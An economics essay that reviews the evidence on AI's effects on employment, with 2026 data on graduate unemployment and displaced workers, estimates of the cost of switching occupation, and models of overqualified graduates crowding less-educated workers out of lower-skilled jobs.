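Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on unemployment. They used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to track people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, because new graduates are looking for work. The summer of 2026 would therefore be a good time to see whether AI is making it harder for them to find jobs.

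The rate did not jump compared with the previous four summers, or rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also calculated a broader rate that included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one. This broader rate was almost two percentage points higher, but it didn't rise significantly either. They found some sign of higher unemployment in 2026 in occupations that people can do remotely.

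This seems to contradict the payroll results, but both could be true. A graduate who can't find a marketing job and works in a café instead is not unemployed, and Fairlie and Wu's sample doesn't include people who stay at university for another degree. If graduates were moving into other occupations, we would expect fewer office jobs without higher unemployment. We would also expect this if AI had so far had very little effect. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires data on which jobs the graduates took.

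Fairlie and Wu list recent studies with conflicting results. Some find lower youth employment and more unemployment claims in exposed occupations, while others find small effects or attribute the changes to other causes. On balance, the evidence suggests that entry-level office hiring has declined, with AI as one plausible cause among several, but that there has been no large wave of layoffs.

### Counting people who have lost jobs

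The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 (SmarterArticles, *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, 2026). A surprisingly high share, about 3%, said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to AI.

Three per cent of respondents is only about 38 people, but the same share of some 160 million workers would mean almost 5 million lost jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), 7.4 million Americans lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 because their employer closed or moved, had too little work or abolished their position. AI is unlikely to account for two-thirds of those losses, so some respondents probably blamed AI for losses with other causes. The bureau's count rose by 1.2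 million from its previous survey, but it didn't ask about AI.

Even a large number of AI layoffs would be hard to see in the totals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) puts layoffs and discharges at about 1.8 million in June 2026. If AI caused 50,000 layoffs a month, that would be less than 3% of the total.

JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data* reports that combined employment in the 18 occupations the bureau tracks as highly exposed fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Excluding medical secretaries, whom the growing health sector still needs, the fall was 1.6%. Employers can shrink an occupation at that rate without dismissing anyone if they do not replace everyone who retires or leaves.

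### Where laid-off workers go

A laid-off accountant can take a similar job, move to other knowledge work or to non-knowledge work, keep looking, return to school or retire. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' displacement survey measures how many displaced workers find work of any kind. It covers people who had been with their employer for at least three years and lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025. The table gives their employment status in January 2026, by age and former industry.

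| Displaced workers | Had a job | Unemployed | Not working or looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.1% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Aged 25 to 54 | 72.9% | 18.1% | 9.0% |
| Aged 55 to 64 | 57.3% | 21.8% | 20.8% |
| Aged 65 and over | 38.6% | 12.4% | 48.9% |
| Professional and technical services | 59.4% | 31.0% | 9.6% |
| Finance | 59.2% | 30.9% | 9.9% |
| Information | 76.8% | 8.1% | 15.1% |
| Construction | 71.3% | 21.3% | 7.4% |
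| Leisure and hospitality | 55.3% | 9.7% | 35.0% |

A third of displaced workers had no job at the time of the survey, and about half of those over 65 had left the workforce, many presumably to retire. In finance and in professional and technical services, almost a third were still looking for work. People from these industries may be able to afford a longer search, or there may be fewer jobs of the kind they want. The industry figures are imprecise because few of the roughly 60,000 households the bureau interviews include someone displaced from finance, for example. The figures also cover everyone an industry employs, so a bank's cleaners count as finance workers.

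Of displaced managers and professionals, 65.3% had found work, almost exactly the same share as displaced service workers. The figure had been 63.1% two years earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job and employment status*. If AI had closed off office work, we would expect displaced managers and professionals to find jobs less often or move to different occupations. The survey's main results for 2026 don't give the occupations they moved to.

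In a February 1998 survey, 71% of re-employed professionals who had lost jobs in 1995 and 1996 were working in the same broad occupation as before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced professional workers most likely to return to same occupation* (1999). Only 2% had taken service jobs, compared with 11% of machine operators and labourers. The other 27% of professionals had moved to other occupations, which could include driving and construction as well as management and sales.

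We can use these shares to estimate roughly how many people ordinary layoffs send into non-knowledge work. About 1.1 million managers and professionals with at least three years in their jobs lost them between 2021 and 2023, and about 690,000 of them had found work by January 2024. If 2% of those who found work took service jobs, about 14,000 people moved into service work over three years. If everyone who found work outside their old broad occupation had gone into non-knowledge work, they would number 200,000, or 0.3% of the workers already there. Including people who had been in their jobs for less than three years might more than double these numbers, but they would still be small.

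The 1998 figures come from a time when professional work was expanding, so most people could return to the same kind of work. If AI reduced demand for most professions at once, far fewer than 71% could do so. The 2% figure for service work would then be a poor guide to how many displaced professionals would take it. It better measures how reluctant professionals are to take service work when they have alternatives.

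Leaving a shrinking occupation isn't always worse than staying. Cortes's *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* reviews evidence on American men in middle-wage routine jobs, the kind that machines and software have been replacing for decades. Men who stayed had slower long-run wage growth than men who left, even those who moved to lower-skilled manual work. The men who left may already have been more ambitious or adaptable, and a product manager has much more pay to lose by moving to manual work than a machine operator does. Still, some displaced workers might move to manual jobs before exhausting every other option.

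### How similar occupations shape moves

People who change occupation tend to choose one with similar tasks, because they can keep using the skills they have. Economists measure the distance between two occupations by comparing how people in each spend their time. Here is a simple invented example:

| Share of working time | Handling information | Dealing with people | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
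| Accountant | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Financial adviser | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Care worker | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Half the sum of the absolute differences between two occupations' rows is the share of working time that someone moving between them would spend differently. An accountant would spend 30% of her time differently if she became a financial adviser and 60% if she became a care worker.

A network model uses distances like these to forecast where people go. Each occupation is a point, and lines connect it to the occupations its workers could enter, with stronger lines for more common or easier moves. In each period, some people lose their jobs and employers open vacancies. Unemployed people apply for jobs in connected occupations, employers hire for the vacancies they have, and applicants who aren't hired stay unemployed and try again.

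Suppose 100 accountants lose their jobs, and 80 apply to become financial advisers and 20 to become care workers. If there are 80 vacancies for advisers, most of the accountants stay in knowledge work. If AI has also reduced those vacancies to 20, then 60 accountants are left over. They can wait or apply for care jobs. If they all applied, the number of accountants competing for those jobs would rise from 20 to 80. So a forecast based on past moves would underestimate the flow into care work if it assumed that AI affected only accountants. It would also leave out competition from advisers who have lost their own jobs.

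AI can also make it easier to move between knowledge jobs. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, particularly to become IT support specialists or office clerks. Those who switched tended to move to higher-paying occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. A person who can do an unfamiliar office job with a chatbot's help has less reason to consider non-knowledge work such as driving. Few people had switched, though, and chatbot use may reflect workers' ambition more than it causes them to move.

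### Who leaves an exposed occupation

The average accountant may be a poor basis for predicting which accountants leave. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models people in the same occupation as being good at different things. The paper groups about 19,000 detailed work tasks into 38 categories and uses a language model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each one. A single category takes up more than half the working time in only 2% of occupations.

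They then estimated people's skills from a long-running survey of Americans' jobs and wages. If someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, her pay as an engineer shows how well she codes. Comparing that with her pay as an economist gives an idea of how well she writes. Someone who has only ever been an economist probably codes less well than the people who chose to become engineers.

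Freund and Mann calculated what would happen if language models automated the tasks most exposed to them, mainly information processing. In exposed office jobs, the workers who were best at those tasks would move to their next-best occupation and take large pay cuts. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work would stay, spend more time on those tasks and earn more.

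The workers who gain the most come from other occupations. Someone who is good with customers but slow at paperwork may have avoided office work, and can move into it once the paperwork is automated. Average pay rises in the occupations most exposed to AI, partly because these newcomers have replaced people who left. The rise therefore doesn't show that AI was good for the original office workers, many of whom were displaced.

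This means that people may move both into and out of jobs such as caring and driving. If a receptionist leaves for care work and a carer takes an office job that AI has made easier, the number of carers stays the same. Crowding depends on how many more people enter non-knowledge work than leave it, so counting only the displaced office workers who enter would exaggerate the pressure.

Freund and Mann's results are projections of changes within jobs, not of the elimination of jobs. Their model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so newcomers do not lower anyone's pay. It can suggest who would move, but not whether they would hurt incumbents. Hampole and colleagues, whose related model Freund and Mann discuss, use CVs and job postings to measure how exposure to AI differs between firms and over time. But all workers in that model start out identical, so it cannot show which people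 in an occupation would leave.

Some evidence from past technologies suggests that an occupation can prosper while some of its members do badly. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues matched the text of important patents to job descriptions and linked them to American workers' tax records. Technologies that automated tasks caused large earnings losses. Technologies that complemented workers raised total employment and wages in the occupations that used them, but workers already in those occupations lost a little on average. Older and better-paid workers lost most, probably because their skills suited the older methods. They would lose a lot by starting again as drivers, so many might retire or hold out for office work instead.

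### Moves into trades, care and teaching in 2026

A laid-off 50-year-old analyst who moves into hands-on work has to abandon skills and often accept lower pay. A 22-year-old graduate has less to abandon and can choose hands-on work before ever applying for an office job, so she doesn't appear in any survey of displaced workers. Because employment in exposed occupations has fallen mostly through reduced hiring of young people, new graduates' choices probably matter more at present than those of laid-off workers.

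*Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) gives the example of Keon Davis, who was studying marketing at the University of Wisconsin–Madison when ChatGPT began to do the tasks he had handled in a summer internship, such as writing outreach emails and researching consumers. Before graduating in 2024, he signed up for Teach for America, which places new teachers in schools, and he now teaches third grade in New York. Davis had not lost a job, and fear of AI was only one of his reasons, but he still added to the supply of teachers.

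Yoder gives several signs that others are making similar choices. Enrolment in Teach for America rose by 43% between 2022 and 2025, and the number of registered apprentices aged 24 or younger rose by 20% between 2022 and 2024. University enrolment is falling in computer science and rising in the health professions. Applications to Teachers of Tomorrow, which trains people entering teaching by an alternative route, rose by 30% in 2026. Its chief executive reports that many incoming participants feared AI would eliminate their previous jobs.

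Teach for America enrolments and apprenticeships are more informative than opinion polls because they are actual moves into training or work. But they don't show what these people would have done otherwise. Many young apprentices would never have taken an office job, and the demand for electricians to build data centres and housing would attract some of them with or without AI. Most of the increase in apprenticeships also came before the largest part of the decline in young people's office employment. Of these signs, only the Teachers of Tomorrow report directly links a previous job to fear of AI, and Teachers of Tomorrow benefits from recruiting such people.

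Yoder notes that there is little research on how many people are retraining because of AI. To measure this, researchers would need to know each newcomer's previous occupation or degree and compare the number from knowledge-work backgrounds with earlier years. A rise in applications does not show how many people are switching, because one person can apply to several programmes and then take an office job.

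Training also delays any effect on workers already in an occupation. Someone who began a nursing degree in 2026 will not compete with qualified nurses for several years, and by then hospitals may need more nurses. Food delivery, by contrast, is work that people can start almost as soon as they sign up.

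## What it costs to change occupation

A laid-off accountant who wants to become an electrician needs a firm that will train her, and she has to live on an apprentice's pay for several years. Most of her tax knowledge will be useless. She may have to move to a town with more building work, and she may hate crawling through lofts in winter. Economists count all of these as switching costs and usually express them in years of pay. Most of these costs would be small if she took a food delivery job instead.

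### What the cost consists of

Of the losses from changing occupation, economists have measured lost skill most directly. Kambourov and Manovskii (2009), in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, found that people with five years in an occupation earn 12% to 20% more than otherwise similar newcomers. Once they accounted for occupational experience, time with the same employer or in the same industry made little difference to pay. An accountant can therefore leave a bank for a hospital without losing much, but if she gives up accountancy after five years, she loses 11% to 17% of her pay. If she regained it evenly over five years in her new occupation, she would lose between a quarter and two-fifths of a year's pay in total.

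CitriniResearch's product manager lost far more than this when she became a driver, because driving pays everyone less than product management does. Economists treat that lasting pay gap as a difference in the value of the two occupations, separate from the switching cost, which is what it takes to move from one to the other.

Training takes time as well as money. In the United States, an electrician usually spends four or five years as a paid apprentice, and a registered nurse needs a nursing qualification and a licence. Suppose driving pays $40,000 a year and nursing pays $80,000, but nursing requires three years without pay and $30,000 in fees. Over ten years, a new driver would earn $400,000 and a trainee nurse would have $530,000 after fees. Over six years, the driver would be ahead, with $240,000 against $210,000. A 35-year-old who can afford three years without a wage therefore has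 good reason to retrain, but a 59-year-old who plans to retire at 65 would earn more by driving.

Moving house and the time spent looking for a new job also count as switching costs. *Trade Shocks and Labor Adjustment* (Artuç, Chaudhuri and McLaren, 2008) left out relocation because too few people in its data changed region. Most later studies build on its method.

Distaste for the work and loss of status are harder to price, partly because they vary so much from person to person. *Trade Policy and Wage Inequality* (Artuç and McLaren, 2012) begins with Matthew Crawford, who has a doctorate in political philosophy and left a Washington think tank to repair motorcycles. He does more thinking in the workshop than he did at the think tank, but most people assume repairing motorcycles was the only job he could get.

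Two executives at the job site Indeed disagree about how fixed such attitudes are, according to *The status problem behind the skilled-trades gap* (Stoller, 2026). Chief executive Deko Idekoba says Americans lack respect for the skilled trades, while chief revenue officer Maggie Hulce thinks people choose sensibly once they see where the jobs and the pay are. Neither offers a measurement of how much status matters. If Hulce is right, status could quickly become a smaller barrier to changing occupation once office jobs become scarce.

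### How economists infer the cost from behaviour

No survey can add up all these items, so economists work backwards from who moves. In Artuç and colleagues' model, a worker in occupation i compares every occupation j once a year, including her own, and chooses the one with the highest value of

β·V_j − C_ij + ε_j

V_j is the expected lifetime value of being in occupation j from next year on, including the wages she expects there and the chance to move again later. The discount factor β (beta) is slightly below one because people care a little less about next year than about this one. C_ij is the average cost of moving from i to j, which is zero if she stays. The last term, ε_j (epsilon), is her personal taste for occupation j this year, which covers influences such as boredom with her present job or a partner's new job in another town.

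The model needs the taste term because pay alone explains very little of who moves. Artuç and colleagues find that about ten times as many people change sector each year as the net changes in sector size require, so most moves cancel each other out. They also cite evidence that about 40% of people who change jobs voluntarily take a pay cut.

With a standard assumption about how tastes vary, the equation predicts how many people move for each person who stays:

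movers ÷ stayers = exp[(β·(V_j − V_i) − C_ij) ÷ ν]

Here ν (nu) measures how widely tastes vary. Suppose two occupations offer equally good prospects and three people move from one to the other for every hundred who stay. The formula then gives the ratio of C to ν, about 3.5, but not the size of either. The cost could be 6.6 years' pay if ν is 1.9, or 0.66 years' pay if ν is 0.19.

How strongly workers respond to wages indicates how high the switching cost is. A one-year pay rise in the other occupation, equal to a tenth of the average wage, would raise the ratio of movers to stayers by about 5% if the cost is 6.6 years' pay, and by about 67% if it is 0.66 years' pay. Economists therefore infer a high cost when they see few people moving despite large wage gaps.

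A weakness of this reasoning is that anything else that makes people seem indifferent to wages, such as errors in the wage data or unpleasant work in the better-paid job, raises the estimate.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates in the table vary widely. The results for Brazil come from Dix-Carneiro's *Trade Liberalization and Labor Market Dynamics* (2014). Two rows come from successive drafts of the same Danish research, Traiberman's *Quantifying the Distributional Implications of Trade* (2015) and *Occupations and Import Competition* (2017).

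| Estimate | Type of move | Cost in years of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Artuç and colleagues, first estimate | Between six US sectors | 13.2 |
| Artuç and colleagues, preferred estimate | Between six US sectors | 6.6 |
| Artuç and colleagues, if most workers cannot move | Between six US sectors | 2.1 for those who can |
| Dix-Carneiro | Between Brazilian sectors | 1.4 to 2.7 (median) |
| Artuç and McLaren | Into one of five broad US occupation groups | 1.2 to 1.4 |
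| Traiberman, 2015 draft | Between 38 Danish occupations | About 10 (median) |
| Traiberman, 2017 draft | Between nearly 40 Danish occupations | About 5 |

Artuç and colleagues halved their first estimate of the switching cost by correcting a timing problem. The survey they used asks people each March about their main job in the previous year, but many seem to have described a recent job instead, so the data covered about five months of moves rather than a full year. The preferred estimate also depends on how much people value the future. It falls from 6.6 to 4.7 if they value next year at 90% of this year instead of 97%.

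The preferred figure also averages over people who could move fairly easily and people who could hardly move at all. To illustrate this, Artuç and colleagues assumed that three-quarters of workers in each sector cannot leave at any given time, which lowers the cost for the others to about two years' pay. They chose that share rather than estimating it, so the result shows how sensitive the average is but does not establish the true cost.

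Anyone who changes occupation by choice bears a net cost far below the average switching cost. In this model, if two occupations offer equal prospects, a worker moves only when her preference for the new one outweighs the whole switching cost. Crawford, for example, presumably didn't feel that he was giving up six years' pay to repair motorcycles.

Artuç and McLaren's estimates are much lower, mainly because their model allows for some jobs being more pleasant than others for everyone. If a well-paid job is dangerous or dull, few people will take it even if it is easy to enter. In a model that leaves out how pleasant jobs are, this reluctance appears as a barrier to entry.

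These differences in how pleasant jobs are can be large, and they do not always favour office work. In the online appendix to the published Danish study, Traiberman values the non-wage side of care work at 2.1 times average annual income, compared with 1.4 for business and legal professionals in finance and related services. Only the difference between the two numbers is meaningful. The figure for care work is high because many Danes do it although it pays badly. Some may love the work and others may have had no better offer, but in either case their choices are weak evidence of how a redundant lawyer would feel about it.

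Lost skill explains another part of the disagreement. The published version, *Occupations and Import Competition* (Traiberman, 2019), finds that ignoring the experience people lose when they switch makes the other costs of switching look three times as large. A worker may turn down a job with higher average pay because she knows she would start at the bottom of its pay range.

Traiberman's summary for New York University, *Spotlight Research Faculty*, gives a figure that sounds much smaller, 31% of income. More than half of this reflects experience and people being better suited to their current work. The figure comes from wage gaps between occupations, so it is probably the share of income lost each year, not a one-time loss. At a 4% interest rate, a 31% gap that lasted 20 years would be worth about four years' income today, close to the 2017 draft's five years.

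The rate at which people change occupation depends on how finely researchers divide up jobs. In the mid-1990s, 21% of American workers changed occupation each year, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Link between Wages and Switching Careers* (2018). Artuç and McLaren, who sort all jobs into five groups, find that only 3% to 5% changed group. Most people who change occupation stay within the same broad group, so the average cost of a change probably understates the cost of moving from office work to construction.

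### What a displaced professional faces

All of these estimates describe people who could have stayed in their occupations. Product managers who become drivers because no software company will employ them have not come to prefer driving, so the move will hurt them more, on average, than it hurts people who switch voluntarily.

A high switching cost does little to keep a displaced office worker out of non-knowledge work if she has no office job to return to. In the model, costs she would have to pay in any new occupation don't affect which one she chooses. Her choice depends on how much more one occupation costs to enter than another, how much each pays, and how long she can afford to wait.

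Artuç and McLaren estimate that entering either of the two office groups costs a college-educated worker about 1.2 years of average pay. Entering service work costs 1.36 years, labouring or driving 1.40, and craft and repair work 1.43. Non-office work therefore costs only about a fifth of a year's average pay more to enter.

The lasting pay gap is much larger. In their data, managers and professionals earned between 99% and 122% of the average wage, depending on the industry, and service workers earned between 51% and 74%. Even the smallest of these gaps, a quarter of the average wage, adds up to two and a half years of average pay over a decade. If these estimates are roughly right, lower pay has kept most professionals out of service work. AI could remove much of that deterrent by lowering office pay or making office jobs impossible to get.

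This result deserves caution. The data end in 2000, and the estimates for college-educated people are imprecise because few of them did manual work. The occupational groups are also very broad. Service work includes waiters, firefighters and childcare workers, and craft work includes mechanics and plasterboard installers, so an average over such a group is a poor guide to entering a licensed trade.

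Economists disagree on whether education makes switching harder. Artuç and colleagues put the cost of changing sector at 7.1 years' pay for young graduates and 3.7 for young people without a degree, though the difference could be due to chance. Graduates' costs appear higher because they changed sector about as often as other people despite larger wage gaps between sectors. In a 2015 draft, Traiberman allows for people being better at some jobs than others and finds that highly educated workers generally face lower costs for the same move. I expect the gaps in graduates' pay to reflect ability as well as barriers, which favours Traiberman's result.

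 Either way, the evidence gives no strong reason to think that a degree traps people in office work.

A worker's field of study may matter more than whether they have a degree. Smeets, Tian and Traiberman (2025), in *Field Choice, Skill Specificity, and Labor Market Disruptions*, followed Danish graduates through their careers. After a 1% fall in wages, business graduates were about six times as likely to leave their occupation as healthcare graduates. Business graduates' skills are useful to many employers, while a nurse's training is worth most in nursing. If newcomers did push down nurses' pay, nurses would find it hard to change occupation.

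Age raises the cost in every study that measures it. Artuç and colleagues estimate a cost of 5.1 years' pay for older workers without a degree and 9.8 for older graduates, both more than a third higher than for the young. The effect is smaller in Traiberman's published estimates, which imply that a given move costs a 50-year-old about 22% more than a 25-year-old. In the paper's 2015 draft, older Danes respond by choosing occupations closer to the ones they know. An older analyst who cannot find such a job may prefer early retirement to an apprenticeship, but she could still take a driving job.

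### Which jobs are easy to enter

A courier needs little more than a vehicle and a phone, and a shop assistant can learn most of the job in a few weeks, so neither has the protection from new entrants that training and licensing requirements give electricians and nurses.

The more people's tastes vary, the less this concentrates displaced workers in the jobs that are easier to enter. Suppose two jobs offer the same prospects, but one costs half a year's pay more to enter. With the variation in tastes that Artuç and McLaren estimate, seven people would choose the job that is easier to enter for every one who chose the other. With the much wider variation that Artuç and colleagues estimate, the ratio would be only 1.3 to one. The lower estimate seems more credible because it allows for differences in how pleasant jobs are. In practice, jobs that are hard to enter also tend to pay more, which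 would draw some people towards them, especially the young.

The most recent figures on these barriers come from McKinsey's September report, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), which projects that about 11 million Americans may have to change occupation over the next decade. Only about one in seven of them could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and almost half would face large skill gaps, lower pay or a need for extra credentials. About 85% of growing jobs require some kind of credential. These are model results that depend on McKinsey's assumptions about how quickly employers automate.

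The 85% figure overstates the barriers for a displaced professional. McKinsey counts degrees as credentials, along with qualifications that employers prefer but the law does not require. A former analyst already has a degree, and employers can drop these preferences when short of staff, but she can do much less about a licence that the law requires.

The figure of one in seven is also a poor guide to crowding. McKinsey calls a pathway direct only if the worker keeps her income, so it doesn't count a product manager's move to driving for lower pay, even if she could start next week. Most of the people in its projection also aren't professionals. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail, and transport and logistics. McKinsey therefore expects many of the jobs that are easiest to enter to shrink, while growth is mostly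 in healthcare, construction and management.

Training time only delays competition from newcomers, but a limit on training places can protect incumbents for much longer. Danish universities cap admission to many popular degrees, and Smeets and colleagues find that the caps keep many students out of fields they would otherwise choose. Without caps, a 1% rise in the lifetime earnings a field offers increases entry to it by about 0.9%.

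Where training places are limited, people compete for admission to the course rather than for the job. Smeets and colleagues find that caps on places favour students with high test scores, who also tend to have the highest earning potential. A young person who would once have studied finance may now apply for nursing and win a place that would have gone to someone with weaker grades. The number of nurses stays the same and their pay need not fall, but the applicant who missed out has to look for work that requires less training, where former office workers may also be applying.

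## Whether employers hire overqualified applicants over less-educated ones

A café needs one worker and advertises the job at the minimum wage, so it cannot offer less. A school-leaver who has served coffee for a year applies, and so does a former marketing analyst who can't find office work. If the manager hires the analyst because she seems more capable, the school-leaver loses a job he would otherwise have had. If the manager hires the school-leaver because he expects the analyst to leave as soon as she finds office work, she stays unemployed.

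In *Underemployment and the Trickle-Down of Unemployment*, Barnichon and Zylberberg (2019) model what happens when managers always choose the more skilled applicant. Their model describes job crowding in detail, and much of its result depends on that assumption.

### Why a graduate gains by applying for a lower job

The model has one market for jobs that need a degree and another for jobs that do not. Each job seeker chooses a market and applies for one vacancy there at random, without knowing where anyone else is applying, so some vacancies attract several applicants and others attract none. An employer with several applicants hires the most productive one, choosing at random if the most productive applicants are equally productive.

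Suppose cafés and shops have 1,000 vacancies and 1,500 non-graduates apply for them. By chance, about 22% of the vacancies get no applicants. The other 777 each hire someone, so a non-graduate has a 52% chance of a job. If 300 graduates then apply too, the chances become:

graduate's chance = (1 − e^(−g)) ÷ g

non-graduate's chance = e^(−g) × (1 − e^(−n)) ÷ n

Here g is the number of graduate applicants per vacancy (0.3) and n is the number of non-graduate applicants per vacancy (1.5). Graduates lose only to other graduates, so 86% of them find work. Non-graduates can get only the vacancies that no graduate applied for, and their chance of finding work falls to 38%. For every 1,000 vacancies, about 259 graduates get jobs, and about 201 fewer non-graduates do than if no graduates had applied.

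If employers ignored qualifications, every applicant would have a 46% chance of being hired, and non-graduates would lose 81 jobs instead of 201. Ranking applicants by qualifications therefore more than doubles non-graduates' job losses, but the number of people in work stays the same because employers fill 835 vacancies either way.

Some of the jobs graduates fill would otherwise have stayed vacant, so graduates take fewer jobs from other workers than they fill. Such vacancies are common when employers are short of staff and rare in a slump. The table shows the results of the same formulas for three labour markets, each with 0.3 graduate applicants per vacancy.

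| Non-graduate applicants per vacancy | Non-graduate's chance of a job before graduates apply | Chance afterwards | Jobs non-graduates lose for every ten graduates who find work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 58% | 3.9 |
| 1.5 | 52% | 38% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 32% | 23% | 9.5 |

A graduate may gain from applying for a job that doesn't need a degree, even though it pays less. Suppose jobs that need a degree pay $48,000 and have 1.5 applicants per vacancy, while a graduate in a café or shop would earn $36,000. Her expected pay is about $25,000 if she applies for a degree job (a 52% chance of $48,000) and $31,000 if she applies for a café or shop job (an 86% chance of $36,000). Graduates keep switching to the lower-paid jobs until expected pay is the same for both.

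Her move raises her own chance of a job from 52% to 86%, mostly because employers hire her ahead of other applicants, but it slightly lowers total employment. An extra applicant adds to the number of people in work only if nobody else applies for the same vacancy. The chance of that is 17% in the cafés and shops, compared with 22% in the market she left.

Barnichon and Zylberberg call the harm an overqualified applicant does to those ranked behind her a ranking externality, meaning that she has no reason to consider it. An earlier draft, *Under-Employment and the Trickle-Down of Unemployment* (2014), illustrates it with Albert, a high-skill worker, and Bob, a low-skill one. Albert's own market has plenty of jobs, while Bob's has few jobs and many applicants. Albert would be first in line for any job in Bob's market, and he may move down for a very small gain and leave Bob and his peers much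 worse off. The harm per newcomer is greatest when Albert is the only high-skill worker in Bob's market, because later high-skill arrivals compete partly with him.

Unemployment can then spread further down. If Bob had a skilled trade or some office training, he might apply for jobs he is overqualified for and outrank the people who usually get them. People outranked for the lowest-skilled jobs have no lower jobs to apply for.

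Pay can also fall in this model. When two equally good people apply for one job, they bid the wage down to the lowest they would accept. A non-graduate earns more than that minimum only if he is the sole applicant, and in the example the chance of this falls from 22% to 17% when the graduates arrive. A graduate competing only with non-graduates keeps part of the extra value she would produce, so she earns more than they would.

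### How far new vacancies could offset the harm

The example holds the number of vacancies fixed. Over time, more productive applicants make opening a café more profitable, and new cafés create jobs for non-graduates too. Barnichon and Zylberberg prove in the online appendix to the published paper (2018) that non-graduates' expected income falls as the first graduates arrive but starts to rise once there are enough of them.

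Further graduate arrivals start to help non-graduates once the number of graduate applicants per vacancy exceeds (1 − β) ÷ (2 − β), where β is the share of a job's value that a worker gets when she is the only applicant. If β is one half, the threshold is one graduate applicant for every three vacancies. Even above the threshold, non-graduates may still be worse off than if no graduates had come.

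That would be encouraging if AI displaced very large numbers of office workers, but it depends on the model's strong assumption that new employers can always sell their output at the same price. A town whose office workers have lost their salaries may not support more cafés, however good the applicants are.

Job creation also makes the two groups' risks unequal. When employers can freely add or remove vacancies, a slump in lower jobs does not reduce graduates' expected income, because they can return to their own market. A slump in graduate jobs still affects non-graduates, because it leads more graduates to compete for lower jobs. This usually hurts non-graduates, although sometimes the extra vacancies outweigh the extra competition.

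### What happened to graduates in recessions

Unemployment among American graduates rises in recessions, and so does the underemployment rate, the share working in occupations that do not require a degree. The American Economic Association's *Understanding "underemployment"* (2019), a summary of Barnichon and Zylberberg's published results, reports an underemployment rate of 38.5% in 2008 and 41.5% in 2012. The number of underemployed graduates grew by about three million, almost half the increase in the number of unemployed people. Underemployment lagged unemployment by five to eight quarters, which suggests that many graduates first looked for jobs that required a degree.

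The recession pushed fewer than three million people into underemployment. About 45 million graduates had jobs at the time, and three percentage points of 45 million is about 1.4 million. The rest of the increase probably reflects growth in the number of graduates, many of whom would have been underemployed in a good year too.

Graduates lose pay when they take jobs that don't require a degree. In the 2014 draft, Barnichon and Zylberberg write that these underemployed graduates earn 30% to 40% less than graduates in matching jobs, but their wage table measures the gap as a percentage of the lower wage. The gap is about 27% of the higher wage, or 22% after controls for characteristics such as age, sex and previous occupation. Underemployed graduates still earn about 15% more than less-educated people in the same detailed occupation. Only about 1.2% of them move to a job that requires a degree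 each month, and the average spell of underemployment lasts about five years.

These facts fit a model in which employers prefer graduates. If employers hired at random, graduates would accept lower pay only if jobs that don't require a degree were much quicker to find. Barnichon and Zylberberg calculate that finding a job that requires a degree would have to take about two years on average to make the pay cut worthwhile. People find both kinds of job about equally quickly, so graduates must have some other reason to take jobs that don't require a degree, such as being hired ahead of less-educated applicants.

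At least some overqualified graduates may simply have had little chance of a matching job, because they had poor marks or a degree that few employers value. Such graduates did not give up good prospects to get hired ahead of less-educated applicants, and employers might not prefer them to an experienced shop assistant. Their higher pay is weak evidence of such a preference, because they may have become supervisors in the same occupation.

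Barnichon and Zylberberg also estimated how much risk graduates pass on to low-skill workers. They simulated the economy from 1976 to 2012, then repeated the simulation with the share of graduates searching for lower jobs held at its average. Graduates' moves into lower jobs in bad times made high-skill workers' expected income about 20% less volatile and low-skill workers' about 15% more volatile. These figures, from the 2014 draft, are only illustrative, because the researchers had vacancy data by occupation only from 2006 and extrapolated the earlier years. They also used construction and sales to represent the whole lower market.

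### The fall in demand for skilled work after 2000

Unlike a recession, which reduces demand for nearly everyone's work, AI could permanently reduce demand for office work while leaving demand for cooks and carers unchanged. The closest historical case may be the period after the technology boom of the 1990s. Beaudry, Green and Sand (2013) argue in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* that American demand for managers, professionals and technical workers stopped growing around 2000 and then fell, while universities kept producing more graduates. Graduates moved into clerical, production and service work and pushed less-educated people further down or out of work.

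Beaudry and colleagues used government survey data on wages and employment from 1979 to 2011 for people aged 18 to 64. The share of Americans in work rose through the 1980s and 1990s, began to fall around 2000 and by 2010 was back near its 1980 level. Employment among people with only a high-school education grew faster than among college graduates before 2000 and fell faster afterwards. In their view, a degree became less a route to professional work than a way of "beating out less educated workers for the Barista or clerical job".

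Their explanation is that skilled workers build things that last. Suppose a company runs 50 software systems, each lasts ten years, and one worker can build one system a year. The company needs five workers to replace the systems that wear out. To double the number of systems over five years, it needs 15 to 20. After that it needs ten, which is twice as many as at the start, but up to half the people it employed during the expansion have to find other work.

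The displaced graduates then take routine jobs, such as clerical and production work. In the model, the wage for routine work cannot fall below the value of what people could produce at home. Employers want only a certain amount of routine work at that wage, and less-educated workers get the work that graduates don't take. Every graduate who takes a routine job therefore displaces at least one less-educated worker. In Beaudry and colleagues' numerical illustration, 100 graduates do the routine work of 105 less-educated workers.

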